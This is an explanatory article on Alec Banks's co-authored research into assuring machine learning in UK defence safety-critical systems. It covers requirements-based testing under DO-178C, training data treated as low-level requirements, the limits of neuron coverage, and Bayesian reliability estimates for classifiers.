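# Alec Banks on assuring machine learning in defence safety-critical systems

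## Who Alec Banks is and how safety-critical software is normally assured

Alec Banks is a Senior Principal Scientist at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Banks studies how engineers can justify trusting a machine when part of its software comes from machine learning and a failure could injure or kill people. Engineers have well-tried methods for ordinary software, which begin with a written statement of what the program must do and end with tests against it. Software that learns its behaviour from examples has no written statement detailed enough for those tests. Since 2019, Banks and co-authors have been working on what could replace that statement.

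Banks's research interests are advanced and dependable autonomy and system safety in defence, according to *Alec Banks*, his profile on the website of RUSI, a London defence think tank. He was also a fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a University of York research programme on the safety of autonomous systems. The university's *Programme Fellows* page lists two of his frequent co-authors as fellows too: Rob Ashmore of Dstl and Xingyu Zhao of the University of Liverpool. The fellowships supported part of Banks's and Zhao's work on their joint papers.

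### The published work

Banks's public record on machine learning rests mainly on five works:

- Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that training data does the job that detailed written requirements do in ordinary software. It is a short position paper.
- Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a way to argue in numbers that a neural network is safe enough. The other authors are James Sharp of Dstl, Valentin Robu, David Flynn, Michael Fisher and Xiaowei Huang.
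- Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, ask whether a standard check on software testing still works for neural networks. They presented it at the SafeAI workshop in February 2021.
- Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate how often a classifier (software that sorts inputs into categories) will pick the wrong category. Banks is third author, with Wei Huang, Victoria Cox of Dstl, Flynn, Sven Schewe and Xiaowei Huang.
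- Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend that method and try it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. The authors are Yi Dong, Wei Huang, Vibhav Bharti, Cox, Banks, Sen Wang, Zhao, Schewe and Xiaowei Huang.

Banks is first author of only the 2019 paper. University researchers lead the three papers that contain most of the mathematics, so the statistical methods are positions he shares with up to eight co-authors rather than his personal invention. Dstl funded part of this joint work through two projects, one on test coverage metrics for AI and one on safety arguments for underwater vehicles that use machine learning.

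All five works carry nearly the same disclaimer. The Ministry of Defence sponsored all or part of the research, which is published for information only. Readers should not treat it as the Ministry's view or as a sign of present or future policy, and it does not override any legal or contractual duty. A contractor therefore cannot cite these papers as proof of what the Ministry will accept, and has to use official documents such as JSP 936, the Ministry's policy on dependable AI.

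Little about Banks is public beyond the papers. In slides from March 2021, Stuart Middleton (2021), a computer scientist at Southampton, names Banks as one of five members of the defence and security committee of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, the coordinating centre of a £33 million UK research programme. That summer Banks and Middleton presented the defence and security workshop at a conference that RUSI and the hub ran together, and Banks took part in the closing session. Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2021) summarise the workshop's project talks in *Trusting Machines*, on subjects such as robot swarms and attacks on GPS, but they record no opinion of Banks's own. RUSI's profile of Banks lists no publications. There may be other talks and papers, but anyone looking for Banks's views has to start with the co-authored technical work.

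### From a system requirement to code

Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as it should. Dstl's introductory booklet, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, divides the task into generating confidence and describing how much there is. In aviation, the main guide to assuring software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Banks and Ashmore use it as their model because they consider it general enough for most safety-related software.

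The method breaks a requirement down in stages until no room for interpretation remains. An invented example is a requirement to warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up.

The system requirement covers the whole aircraft: *warn the pilot before a wheels-up landing*. From it the engineers derive a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do: *turn the warning on when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down, and keep it off otherwise*. Next comes a low-level requirement, which states how the software must do it, precisely enough for a programmer to code directly. Here it might tell the programmer to read the height from the radar altimeter and the gear position from a lock switch ten times a second, set the warning to off, and then set it to on if the height is under 500 and the switch is open. Low-level requirements often contain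 formulae or near-code for this reason. The programmer has almost nothing left to decide:

```
warning = off
if height < 500 and not gear_locked:
    warning = on
```

Before anyone writes those lines, reviewers check the low-level requirement. Banks and Ashmore list seven properties that reviewers look for under DO-178C. The requirement must comply with the high-level one, be accurate and consistent, suit the computer that will run the software, be verifiable, conform to standards, be traceable, and be algorithmically correct. In the example, a reviewer would ask whether the altimeter reports in feet or metres, and whether the aircraft's processor can run the check ten times a second. Traceability lets a reviewer follow any line of code back to the reason it exists.

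DO-178C is one of several standards, and industries differ in the details. Banks and Ashmore draw on earlier work by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, who summarised what the standards have in common as "4+1" principles. The first four are that developers should identify system-level safety requirements, preserve their intent at each stage as they are broken down into more detailed ones, show that the finished software satisfies them, and find and deal with any new hazards the software introduces. The extra principle is that the more the software contributes to the risk, the more confident developers need to be that they have met the other four.

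### Testing against the requirements

Once the code exists, testers derive test cases from the requirements and run them. According to Ashmore and Banks, they measure whether each test passed and how much of the program's internal structure the whole set of tests exercised, which is called structural coverage.

Engineers use three common measures of coverage, each stricter than the last. *Statement coverage* requires the tests to execute every statement. *Branch coverage* requires every decision to come out both true and false. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that changing any single condition in a decision, and nothing else, can change the outcome. The table applies these measures to the wheels-up warning. Its last column gives the output if the programmer had typed "or" where the requirement has "and".

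| Test | Below 500 feet? | Gear unlocked? | Correct output | Output with the "or" mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | on | on |
| B | no | no | off | off |
| C | no | yes | off | on |
| D | yes | no | off | on |

Test A alone executes every statement. Adding test B achieves branch coverage, because the decision has now been both true and false, but the faulty program passes both tests. MC/DC needs A, C and D. Comparing A with C shows that height matters, and comparing A with D shows that the gear matters. Both C and D expose the mistake. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as eleven tests. DO-178C requires more thorough testing as the danger rises. Statement coverage is enough for some software, but developers must achieve MC/DC where a failure could be catastrophic.

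Coverage matters because passing tests can mislead. If the programmer leaves out something that the requirements ask for, a test will fail. If the requirements themselves have a gap, the tests inherit it and may all pass. Suppose that every test of the wheels-up warning passes, but the coverage tool reports a few lines that never ran, which silence the warning when someone flips a maintenance switch. Ashmore and Banks give three possible explanations for a result like this:

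1. The software is right and the requirements are incomplete. Ground crews do need to silence the warning, and nobody wrote that down. The engineers add the requirement and a test for it.
2. The requirements are right and the software does something extra. A programmer left the lines in after debugging, and in flight they could mute a real warning. The engineers remove them.
3. Both are right and the set of tests is incomplete. The requirement exists and the testers overlooked it, so they write the missing test.

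In each case, the unexecuted lines show the engineers where to look. Together, the two measurements therefore support a claim about both what the software does and what it does not do, which passing tests alone could not establish.

The claim has limits even for ordinary software. Ashmore and Banks note that complete requirements-based testing with full coverage does not guarantee error-free code. Such testing also cannot fix a bad requirement. In the invented example above, the code matches the requirement exactly and passes tests A to D, but the warning would sound after nearly every take-off, as soon as the pilot raised the wheels below 500 feet.

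The method also depends on three conditions that are easy to overlook because ordinary software so often meets them. The requirements must be complete, unambiguous and verifiable. Engineers must be able to break them down step by step, so that they can combine the results of small tests into confidence in the whole system. The software must also be built from small units of code whose structure closely matches their behaviour. Otherwise, engineers can infer little about what the program will do from knowing that a line has run.

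### Safety cases and certificates

Testing the code alone cannot show whether the aircraft is safe, because safety also depends on the altimeter, the pilot, the runway and whether the original requirement was sensible. To address this, engineers use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a way to give grounds for confidence and help people decide on certification.

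A safety case has claims, arguments and evidence. For the wheels-up warning, the top claim might be that the system is acceptably safe for this type of aircraft landing on paved runways. The argument could divide that claim by the ways the system might do harm. It might stay silent when it should sound, or it might sound so often for no reason that pilots learn to ignore it. Each of these failures gets its own smaller claim, and the engineers keep dividing until they reach claims that evidence can support directly, such as test results, coverage figures, failure records for the altimeter, or flight trials. They also write down their assumptions, for example that mechanics inspect the lock switch on schedule. Zhao and colleagues draw their safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams claims as goals and evidence as solutions. Dong and colleagues use an alternative notation called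 Claims-Arguments-Evidence.

A certificate of compliance with a standard supports only the narrower claim that the developers did what the standard requires. This is useful evidence, since a standard like DO-178C draws on a great deal of engineering experience, but it is evidence about how people built the software. If an air force moved the invented aircraft from paved runways to the deck of a ship, its software would still comply with DO-178C, but the safety case would need new work because its claim was about runways. The safety consultancy Adelard therefore treats compliance as one source of evidence, alongside experience of using a system and direct analysis of the product.

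Safety cases are more flexible than standards, but their quality depends more on the people who construct and challenge them, because a standard gives an assessor a fixed list of things to check. Dong and colleagues concede that analysts with too little engineering knowledge or data may do the underlying analysis badly, a danger they see in any kind of assurance. They still favour safety cases for machine learning. Writing in 2021, they found a lack of validated standards for systems that learn, and an emerging consensus in industry and universities that assurance should rely on structured arguments.

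### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Suppose the designers of the invented aircraft replace the lock switch with a camera pointed at the wheels. They can still easily write the high-level requirement, which is to classify each image as "locked down" or "not locked down". But they can't write the low-level requirement, because the computer receives each image as a grid of numbers, and nobody can write out which grids show a locked wheel, allowing for rain, glare and mud.

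So they train a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given an image, the network produces a probability for each label, and the software chooses the most probable label. The weights start out more or less random, so the first answers do too. The engineers collect thousands of images, each with its correct label. A training program runs these through the network and uses a formula called the loss function to score how far the answers are from the labels. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many passes through the images, the network gives mostly correct answers, and the engineers can stop adjusting the weights and install it.

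People still choose the number of layers in the network, the loss function and the size of each adjustment. The learning algorithm is ordinary software, and Banks and Ashmore consider it possible and desirable to develop it from high-level and low-level requirements in the usual way. But nobody writes the rule that leads from a particular image to a particular answer. That rule exists only as the combined effect of the weights, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them what the network will do with the next image. Better documentation would not solve this problem. Banks and Ashmore observe that if engineers could specify the exact behaviour they wanted, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety-related job.

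The labelled images supply some of what is missing, though Zhao and colleagues caution that a dataset is at best an incomplete description of the problem. But it is also the most detailed description the developers have of the behaviour they want, so Banks and Ashmore propose treating it as a form of low-level requirement.

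## Training data as requirements, and the limits of neural network testing

Banks and Ashmore judge machine learning against the "4+1" principles of software safety. They conclude that current practices can arguably satisfy only the first principle and the "+1" principle.

| Principle | Can developers satisfy it with machine learning? |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify safety requirements for the whole system | Yes |
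| 2. Preserve their intent at each stage of detail | Not adequately: nobody can write the exact behaviour as low-level requirements |
| 3. Show that the finished software satisfies them | Not adequately: testers cannot verify the exact behaviour |
| 4. Find and deal with hazards the software introduces | Not adequately: engineers cannot predict the behaviour well enough to look for hazards |
| +1. Match confidence to the software's share of the risk | Yes |

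Principle 1 is no harder to meet than before, because engineers can list the dangers of a wheels-up landing without knowing how the warning will be built. It is less clear why the "+1" principle passes. If developers cannot show that a network meets its requirements, they have no obvious way to gain the extra confidence that a more dangerous use requires. They can still check more thoroughly when the risk is higher, or keep machine learning out of the riskiest jobs, and Banks and Ashmore may mean only that.

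Engineers could also accept an unpredictable network and use ordinary software to monitor or overrule it at runtime. Banks and Ashmore think this might solve some of the problems but could also remove the benefit of using machine learning. Suppose a network decides whether a drone has landed, and a simple rule overrules it whenever the altimeter reads more than 50 feet. Engineers can verify the rule completely, but it gives the wrong answer if the altimeter sticks at a high reading after the drone lands. Coping with messy readings was the reason for using a network. Zhao and colleagues mention a milder approach, in which a simpler, formally verified classifier takes over only when the main one has low confidence. This helps only if the main classifier's confidence drops when it is wrong.

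### Nine checks on training data

Banks and Ashmore focus on principle 2, the step from high-level to low-level requirements. They treat training data as an abstract form of low-level requirement, so they ask what a reviewer should check in it and translate DO-178C's seven properties into nine areas where developers need confidence in the data.

| The training data... | DO-178C property it reflects |
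|---|---|
| D1. relates to the intent of the high-level requirement | Traceable; algorithmically correct |
| D2. does not contain bias | Algorithmically correct |
| D3. is sufficient | Compliant with the high-level requirement |
| D4. is correct in form and meaning | Accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct |
| D5. addresses normal and robustness behaviours | Compliant with the high-level requirement |
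| D6. is self-consistent | Accurate and consistent |
| D7. conforms to standards | Conforming to standards |
| D8. is compatible with the target computer | Compatible with the target computer |
| D9. is verifiable | Verifiable |

D7, D8 and D9 carry over almost unchanged, although Banks and Ashmore concede that direct verification may be impossible when the data is used only to teach general behaviour. The others change more because a written rule applies to every case it describes, whereas compliance with data depends partly on how many examples there are and whether they include broken sensors.

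Every DO-178C property has at least one counterpart among the nine data areas. Banks and Ashmore take this to suggest that the nine areas are necessary, but say it does not make them sufficient. The table does not fully support the claim that all nine are necessary. Without D2, for example, algorithmic correctness would still have D1 and D4 as counterparts. Only D1, D7, D8 and D9 are the sole counterpart of some property, so the case for the other five rests on engineering judgement about what goes wrong with data. The list leaves out what Banks and Ashmore call "meta-considerations", such as where the data came from, who controlled it and whether an investigator could audit it later.

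### The drone-landing detector

In their fictional worked example, a medium-sized drone has to detect that it has landed on an unprepared strip, where the usual weight-operated switch on the undercarriage would not work. The designers use a neural network with four inputs: vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. It classifies the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The high-level requirement lists those inputs and outputs, and the training data has to supply the rest of the requirements.

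The engineers record a light aircraft landing on various surfaces and in different weather. They get few recordings because flights are expensive and few crews would land with deliberately broken instruments. They therefore use a generative model to produce a larger synthetic dataset from the recordings, and train the network on that.

Synthetic data makes several of the checks harder. A reviewer needs detailed knowledge of both the drone and the generating tool to confirm that the data matches the intent of the requirement (D1). Bias (D2) can grow, because if most of the recordings came from dry days, the generative model would multiply the imbalance. Simple tools can check the format and range of the numbers (D4). Checking that the numbers mean what they should is harder and includes looking for signs that an attacker has altered a small fraction of the data.

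If data is sparse (D3) because the engineers could not record landings in some conditions, the operator may have to keep the drone out of those conditions until more data arrives. The gap in the evidence then becomes a limit on use that pilots and commanders can act on.

For robustness (D5), Banks and Ashmore suggest including landings where the altimeter reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. They think it is reasonable to expect the network to cope with one failed input, but not three at once. Synthetic examples are especially useful here because real ones would be dangerous to collect.

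Consistency (D6) is harder to achieve than it appears. On a very smooth landing in the wet, stray reflections may make the altimeter read high while both accelerations stay low, so the readings resemble flight but are labelled "landing". If the two classes overlap, more examples of the same kind will not separate them, and the designers may have to add a sensor. The case also complicates the rule about failures. Only the altimeter is wrong, yet three of the four inputs resemble flight, so the number of faulty sensors is a poor guide to which difficult cases the data should contain.

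Banks and Ashmore suggest finding inconsistencies statistically, by looking for examples that share a label but have very different readings. That test would also flag the failed-altimeter landings that D5 calls for, so someone would still have to judge each flagged example.

### What a dataset leaves open

The low-level requirement for the wheels-up warning specified the output for every height and gear position, whereas a dataset specifies it only for the examples it contains. For inputs between those examples, the output depends on the learning algorithm and the structure of the network, as Banks and Ashmore acknowledge. Two programmers who follow the same low-level requirement should produce programs that behave alike, but two training runs on the same data can produce networks that give different outputs for the same input. Zhao and colleagues say that learning from data only partly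 makes up for the missing trace from requirements to code.

Perfect data would therefore not prove that the network had learned the right behaviour. Banks and Ashmore do not claim that it would, since they set aside the final implementation and call the nine areas a bare minimum. Their analogy is most useful for helping reviewers decide where to look.

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the six stages of AMLAS, a method from the University of York. They regard data as an encoding of the specification, as Banks and Ashmore do, but developers using AMLAS must first state what the network has to achieve and then write explicit requirements for the data. Richard Hawkins and his co-author Ibrahim Habli also helped formulate the 4+1 principles.

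Their example is a car that must recognise stop signs. The safety requirement is to detect a sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. The developers turn this and two related requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of object detection. The network must reach that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. The developers specify the data only after setting this target, under four headings: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

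The headings overlap with D1 to D6, but the example shows how quickly they become demanding. Completeness requires samples of every viable combination of conditions, and the ranges in the example allow up to 1,728 combinations. The developers find too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They also have too few examples of warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so they merge these signs into a single class. This balances the data but changes the specification, because the network can no longer tell one animal warning from another.

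AMLAS also requires a separate verification dataset, which people independent of the developers collect and fill with realistic but difficult cases. This checks the trained network as well as its training data, a step that the nine areas do not cover. The dataset is still only a sample, and Paterson and colleagues say that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems. Training is also partly random, and in their example the developers train many different networks, find several that meet the requirements, and have to choose between them.

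Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues say in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025) that AMLAS gives only high-level guidance on writing the requirements. Their example is a car that keeps itself centred in a highway lane. The car must stay within a safe area, with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of failure per hour. From this they derived a requirement that the error in the car's estimated position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. They then set targets for the network, including accuracy of at least 0.889, recall (the share of real lane markings it finds) above 0.910, and precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995.

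An engineer can trace these targets back to a hazard, which a dataset alone does not allow. But deriving them depends on judgement. When Shahbeigi and colleagues modelled errors that persist from frame to frame, they calculated a required accuracy of 0.973. They settled on 0.889 after considering other safeguards and validation results, yet used the stricter error limit to calculate recall and precision. They left requirements for the dataset itself to future work, so the trace from the hazard stops just short of the training data, which Banks and Ashmore treat as the low-level requirement.

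Others see the same gap. The survey by Hawkins and Shahbeigi in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025) found little work that systematically derives such requirements or links them to the whole system. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists better tools for specifying data requirements as its first research gap.

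The basic idea has nevertheless spread. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) follows ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive specification that treats data as a safety-critical artefact and requires version control and traceability. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes developers of systems built on language models writing requirements directly as test datasets and scoring rules, which specify how to judge a model rather than how to train it.

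### Why coverage means less for a neural network

The simplest equivalent of structural coverage for a neural network is *neuron coverage*, which researchers introduced in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore. A neuron is a small unit that combines its inputs into one number, its activation. Testers choose a threshold, and a neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds the threshold on at least one test:

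```
neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold on at least one test
                  ------------------------------------------------
                             all neurons in the network
```

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give a six-neuron example in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* where coverage falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

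Later measures look at groups of neurons within a layer, or at how one layer affects the next. Ashmore helped to design a version of MC/DC for neural networks, which requires tests to show that each neuron can independently affect neurons in the next layer. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presented these criteria as both demanding and practical to compute. Three years later, Ashmore and Banks were more sceptical. They named four conditions that make coverage work for ordinary software and concluded that neural networks meet none of them:

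1. *There is a complete set of requirements.* Neural networks tackle open-ended problems, for which nobody has such a set.
2. *Engineers can break the requirements down.* They can do so only part of the way.
3. *Behaviour follows closely from structure.* The link between a neuron's activation and the network's behaviour is indirect and poorly understood.
4. *Testers can measure coverage efficiently.* Highly optimised hardware may not reveal the activations of individual neurons.

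The most serious problem is the loose link between structure and behaviour. Lennon and Ashmore (2017), in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software*, pointed out that the structure of the code matters much less in a neural network. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, explain that almost every test exercises almost every neuron, and that behaviour changes with the size of the activations. Finding an inactive neuron does not help much either. When tests of the wheels-up warning missed a few lines of code, an engineer could read those lines and discover the maintenance switch. But when no test activated a neuron in one of Usman and colleagues' networks, they could say only that the neuron might be unnecessary or the tests might be inadequate.

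Ashmore and Banks list techniques that can partly substitute for coverage. To show that a network satisfies its requirements, developers can check that small adversarial changes to an input do not change the answer, or calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs. They can also build logical rules into the training, and write requirements in the disciplined way that the 2019 paper proposes. To show that the requirements account for the network's behaviour, testers can draw tests from possible inputs, expected operation, failures and attacks. They can also search for backdoors (hidden triggers planted by an attacker) and use formal methods to infer properties of the trained network. However, Paterson and colleagues report that formal verification cannot yet handle the size of many industrial networks, and that proofs about tiny changes to an input can lose their practical meaning.

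### Other uses for neuron coverage

Although Ashmore and Banks reject neuron coverage as a replacement for ordinary structural coverage, they suggest five other uses. Developers could use it to:

- decide whether collecting more training data is worthwhile
- compare the training data with independent verification data, from the network's perspective
- generate new inputs that usefully extend the training data
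- choose the better-covered of two networks that perform similarly
- monitor a network in operation by comparing its activations with a benchmark

The evidence for neuron coverage is weakest when it is used to generate new inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this use in 2020 on eight image-recognition and steering networks. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard methods for fooling a network, added a term that pushed more neurons to activate, and varied its strength to produce 2,095 test sets. They then correlated neuron coverage with three qualities of a good test set, with 64 results for each quality. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with finding defects in only 2 results and a negative correlation in 33. The corresponding counts were 1 and 44 for natural-looking images, and 3 and 21 for an even spread of predicted labels.

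The experiment counted a successful attack as a defect. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the added term for activating more neurons, and 35% of the time with that term at its highest setting. Some of that drop may come from the experiment's design, because an attack that must also activate more neurons has two goals to balance. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

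Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found similar results for language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*, which tested seven coverage criteria on five models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the criteria respond mainly to novelty. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 4.56% more adversarial examples according to the abstract, but 3.35% more according to the introduction.

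Coverage does better at comparing how varied two datasets are. Usman and colleagues tested a network on sets of 800 handwritten digit images, which ranged from a single repeated digit to all ten. Accuracy stayed at about 96% to 97%, so it could not distinguish narrow sets from broad ones. Eleven of the 14 coverage measures were highest for the set with all ten digits. One exception was simple neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, which reached 100% even with a single digit. When the researchers added images containing a backdoor trigger, only five of the 14 measures rose. Ren and colleagues found that coverage tracked one kind of diversity in 26 of 33 configurations and another kind in 30.

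Developers cannot use NLC, a newer measure of how widely neuron activations vary, to decide whether they have enough data. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC has no maximum and that adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two tests. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage and fault-finding are separate qualities, since a test set full of unusual cases may find many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested.

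Using coverage to choose between networks has a similar weakness, because different measures can rank the networks differently. Usman and colleagues tested two digit-recognition networks with accuracies of 90.6% and 92.8%. One version of MC/DC gave the less accurate network 100% coverage and the other 15%. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 reversed the order, giving the less accurate network 31% and the other 74%. None of these experiments tested coverage as a runtime monitor. The hardware problem that Ashmore and Banks identified would also affect such a monitor, which needs individual activations that the onboard computer may not make available.

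## Estimating reliability and building a safety case

Banks and his university co-authors try to estimate how often a neural network will be wrong in service, and how much confidence an assessor should have in that estimate. A reviewer can approve a training dataset, and a tester can report high coverage, without knowing this error rate. The estimate can support a numerical claim in a safety case.

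In their 2020 framework, Zhao and colleagues use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a system fails when given one random demand. The measure comes from conventional safety engineering and suits equipment that acts only when needed, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system. For a classifier, each image is a demand and each wrong label that affects safety is a failure.

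The random demand comes from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system will meet in real use. A network that misreads snow-covered runways could therefore have a high pfd in Norway and a very low one in Egypt with the same weights.

The required probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on the rest of the system. A classifier can be less reliable if a second channel catches its mistakes. But Zhao and colleagues point out that a hard demand is likely to make both channels fail, so engineers cannot simply multiply the two failure probabilities.

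### Three sources of error

Zhao and colleagues split a network's error rate into three parts and match each part to a stage of development. The last column gives invented figures for a network that is wrong on 0.8% of inputs.

| Part | What it measures | Stage that deals with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | Errors that even the best possible classifier would make | Initial planning and data collection | 0.1% |
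| Approximation error | The gap between the best possible classifier and the best network with the chosen architecture | Choosing the architecture | 0.2% |
| Estimation error | The gap between that best network and the one that training produced | Training | 0.5% |

Developers can in principle reduce the approximation and estimation errors to zero. Zhao and colleagues compare this with work under DO-178C, which they see as building confidence that a program has no faults. The Bayes error remains because some inputs have no single right answer. If two experts label the same blurred image differently, training cannot make a network match both labels.

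### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely an assessor thinks each possible value of the probability of failure on demand is before seeing any operating data. Each demand without a failure shifts belief towards lower values. Safety-critical systems rarely fail, so the data may do little to correct a bad prior. Zhao and colleagues warn that even a prior that treats all values as equally likely can make the result dangerously optimistic.

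Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and four co-authors first described in 2011, requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below some bound. The calculation then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the worst prediction.

In an invented example, an assessor has confidence θ that a program is perfect, so that its pfd is zero, and no opinion about how bad it is otherwise. The program handles n demands without failing, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it will handle n more. A perfect program certainly will. Let x be the chance that an imperfect program survives n demands, so that its chance of surviving 2n is x². The chance of n more successes, given the first n, is:

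```
         θ + (1 − θ)x²
R(x) =  ---------------
         θ + (1 − θ)x
```

The worst case is the x that makes R smallest. Spreading the remaining belief over several values of x cannot give a lower result than putting it all on that one. If k is θ/(1 − θ), setting the derivative of R to zero gives x² + 2kx − k = 0. The solution is x = √(k² + k) − k, where R equals 2x. The worst-case chance is about 0.974 when θ is 0.9 (k = 9), and about 0.828 when θ is 0.5 (k = 1).

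With 90% confidence and 1,000 past demands, the worst case is an imperfect program that fails about once in 1,400 demands, because a much worse program would probably have failed already and a much better one would probably survive the next 1,000 demands too.

The value of n does not matter in this example because the forecast is always as long as the record. The worst-case chance improves when the record is long compared with the forecast. If the program has already handled ten times as many demands as the assessor wants to predict, even 50% prior confidence gives a worst-case chance of about 0.974 that it will handle the predicted demands without failure.

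For a real classifier, the assessor has to replace a pfd of zero with a small upper bound, because Bayes error makes perfection implausible. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. The worst-case chance of n more successes is now 0.974 × 0.9999ⁿ, which is 0.881 for 1,000 demands and 0.358 for 10,000. Extending the record no longer justifies an equally long forecast, because even a classifier that meets the bound will eventually fail.

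The method protects against a badly shaped prior, but not against an assessor whose 90% confidence should have been 60%. Zhao and colleagues suggest formal verification as one source for the bound. In their simplified picture, all possible inputs lie along a line, and a tool proves that the network's label stays the same within a certain distance of each example. If those stretches covered 97% of the line, and every input were equally likely, the error rate could not exceed 3%. The assessor would still have to allow for bugs in the tool and for neighbouring inputs whose true label differs from the example's.

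A bound of 3% is far above 1 in 10,000, and real images have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more space between examples. Zhao and colleagues list quantifying the assessor's confidence as an open challenge. They expect that linking other development work to the error rate will require expert judgement and records from similar networks.

### Estimating the error rate in four steps

The later reliability model estimates a classifier's error rate by testing the network itself. Zhao and colleagues presented it at a workshop in 2021, and Dong and colleagues published an extended version in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems* in November 2022.

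The model estimates the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), the classifier's equivalent of pfd. In the first version of the journal paper *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) say that accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of pmi. Test sets rarely match the operational profile, cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and do not show whether a slight change to an input would change the classifier's answer.

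The workshop paper explains the method with a problem posed by the engineering company Siemens Mobility. A classifier must sort points on a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. *Divide the inputs into cells.* Each cell should be so small that everything in it has the same correct label. This relies on an observation called r-separation: in real image datasets, examples from different classes lie at least a minimum distance apart. From the data, the researchers estimated a limit of 0.004013 and chose cells 0.004 wide, which divides the square into 250 × 250 cells.
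2. *Estimate each cell's share of use, Opᵢ.* They placed a smooth bump over every data point and added the bumps together to approximate the operational profile.
3. *Estimate each cell's error rate, λᵢ.* They drew random points from the cell and counted how many the network mislabelled. The correct label came from data in the cell. If the cell was empty, they used the network's own majority vote. If it contained both classes, they assumed that the network was always wrong there.
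4. *Add up the results.* Each cell's error rate counts in proportion to its use, so λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ, where λ is the pmi.

An invented classifier with only three cells shows how strongly the answer depends on the operational profile:

| Cell | Error rate | Share of use in summer | Share of use in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 70% | 50% |
| Rain | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Fog | 20% | 5% | 25% |
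| **pmi** | | **1.3%** | **5.3%** |

The network is the same in both seasons, but its pmi is four times as high in winter.

### Results on synthetic data and images

The researchers tested the model on the Siemens problem and on two other sets of points, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Simple average of cell error rates | Estimated pmi | Printed 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
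| Siemens | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

In the Siemens problem, the pmi is higher than the simple average because most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common.

The difference between the pmi and the test error is harder to explain. The workshop paper attributes it to the network's robustness, but it also assumes that the dataset is a random sample from the operational profile. Under that assumption, ordinary test error is itself an estimate of the pmi, so the two figures should be close. Instead, they differ almost fourfold on the Siemens problem and almost tenfold on the sparse data.

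A small test set might account for part of the gap. The rule for empty cells might account for more. It labels an empty cell by the network's own vote, so if the network mislabels the entire cell, the wrong label counts as correct and the cell's error rate comes out as zero. The gap is smallest on the dense data, which is consistent with missing data being the cause. Until someone explains the gap, a cautious assessor would use the higher figure.

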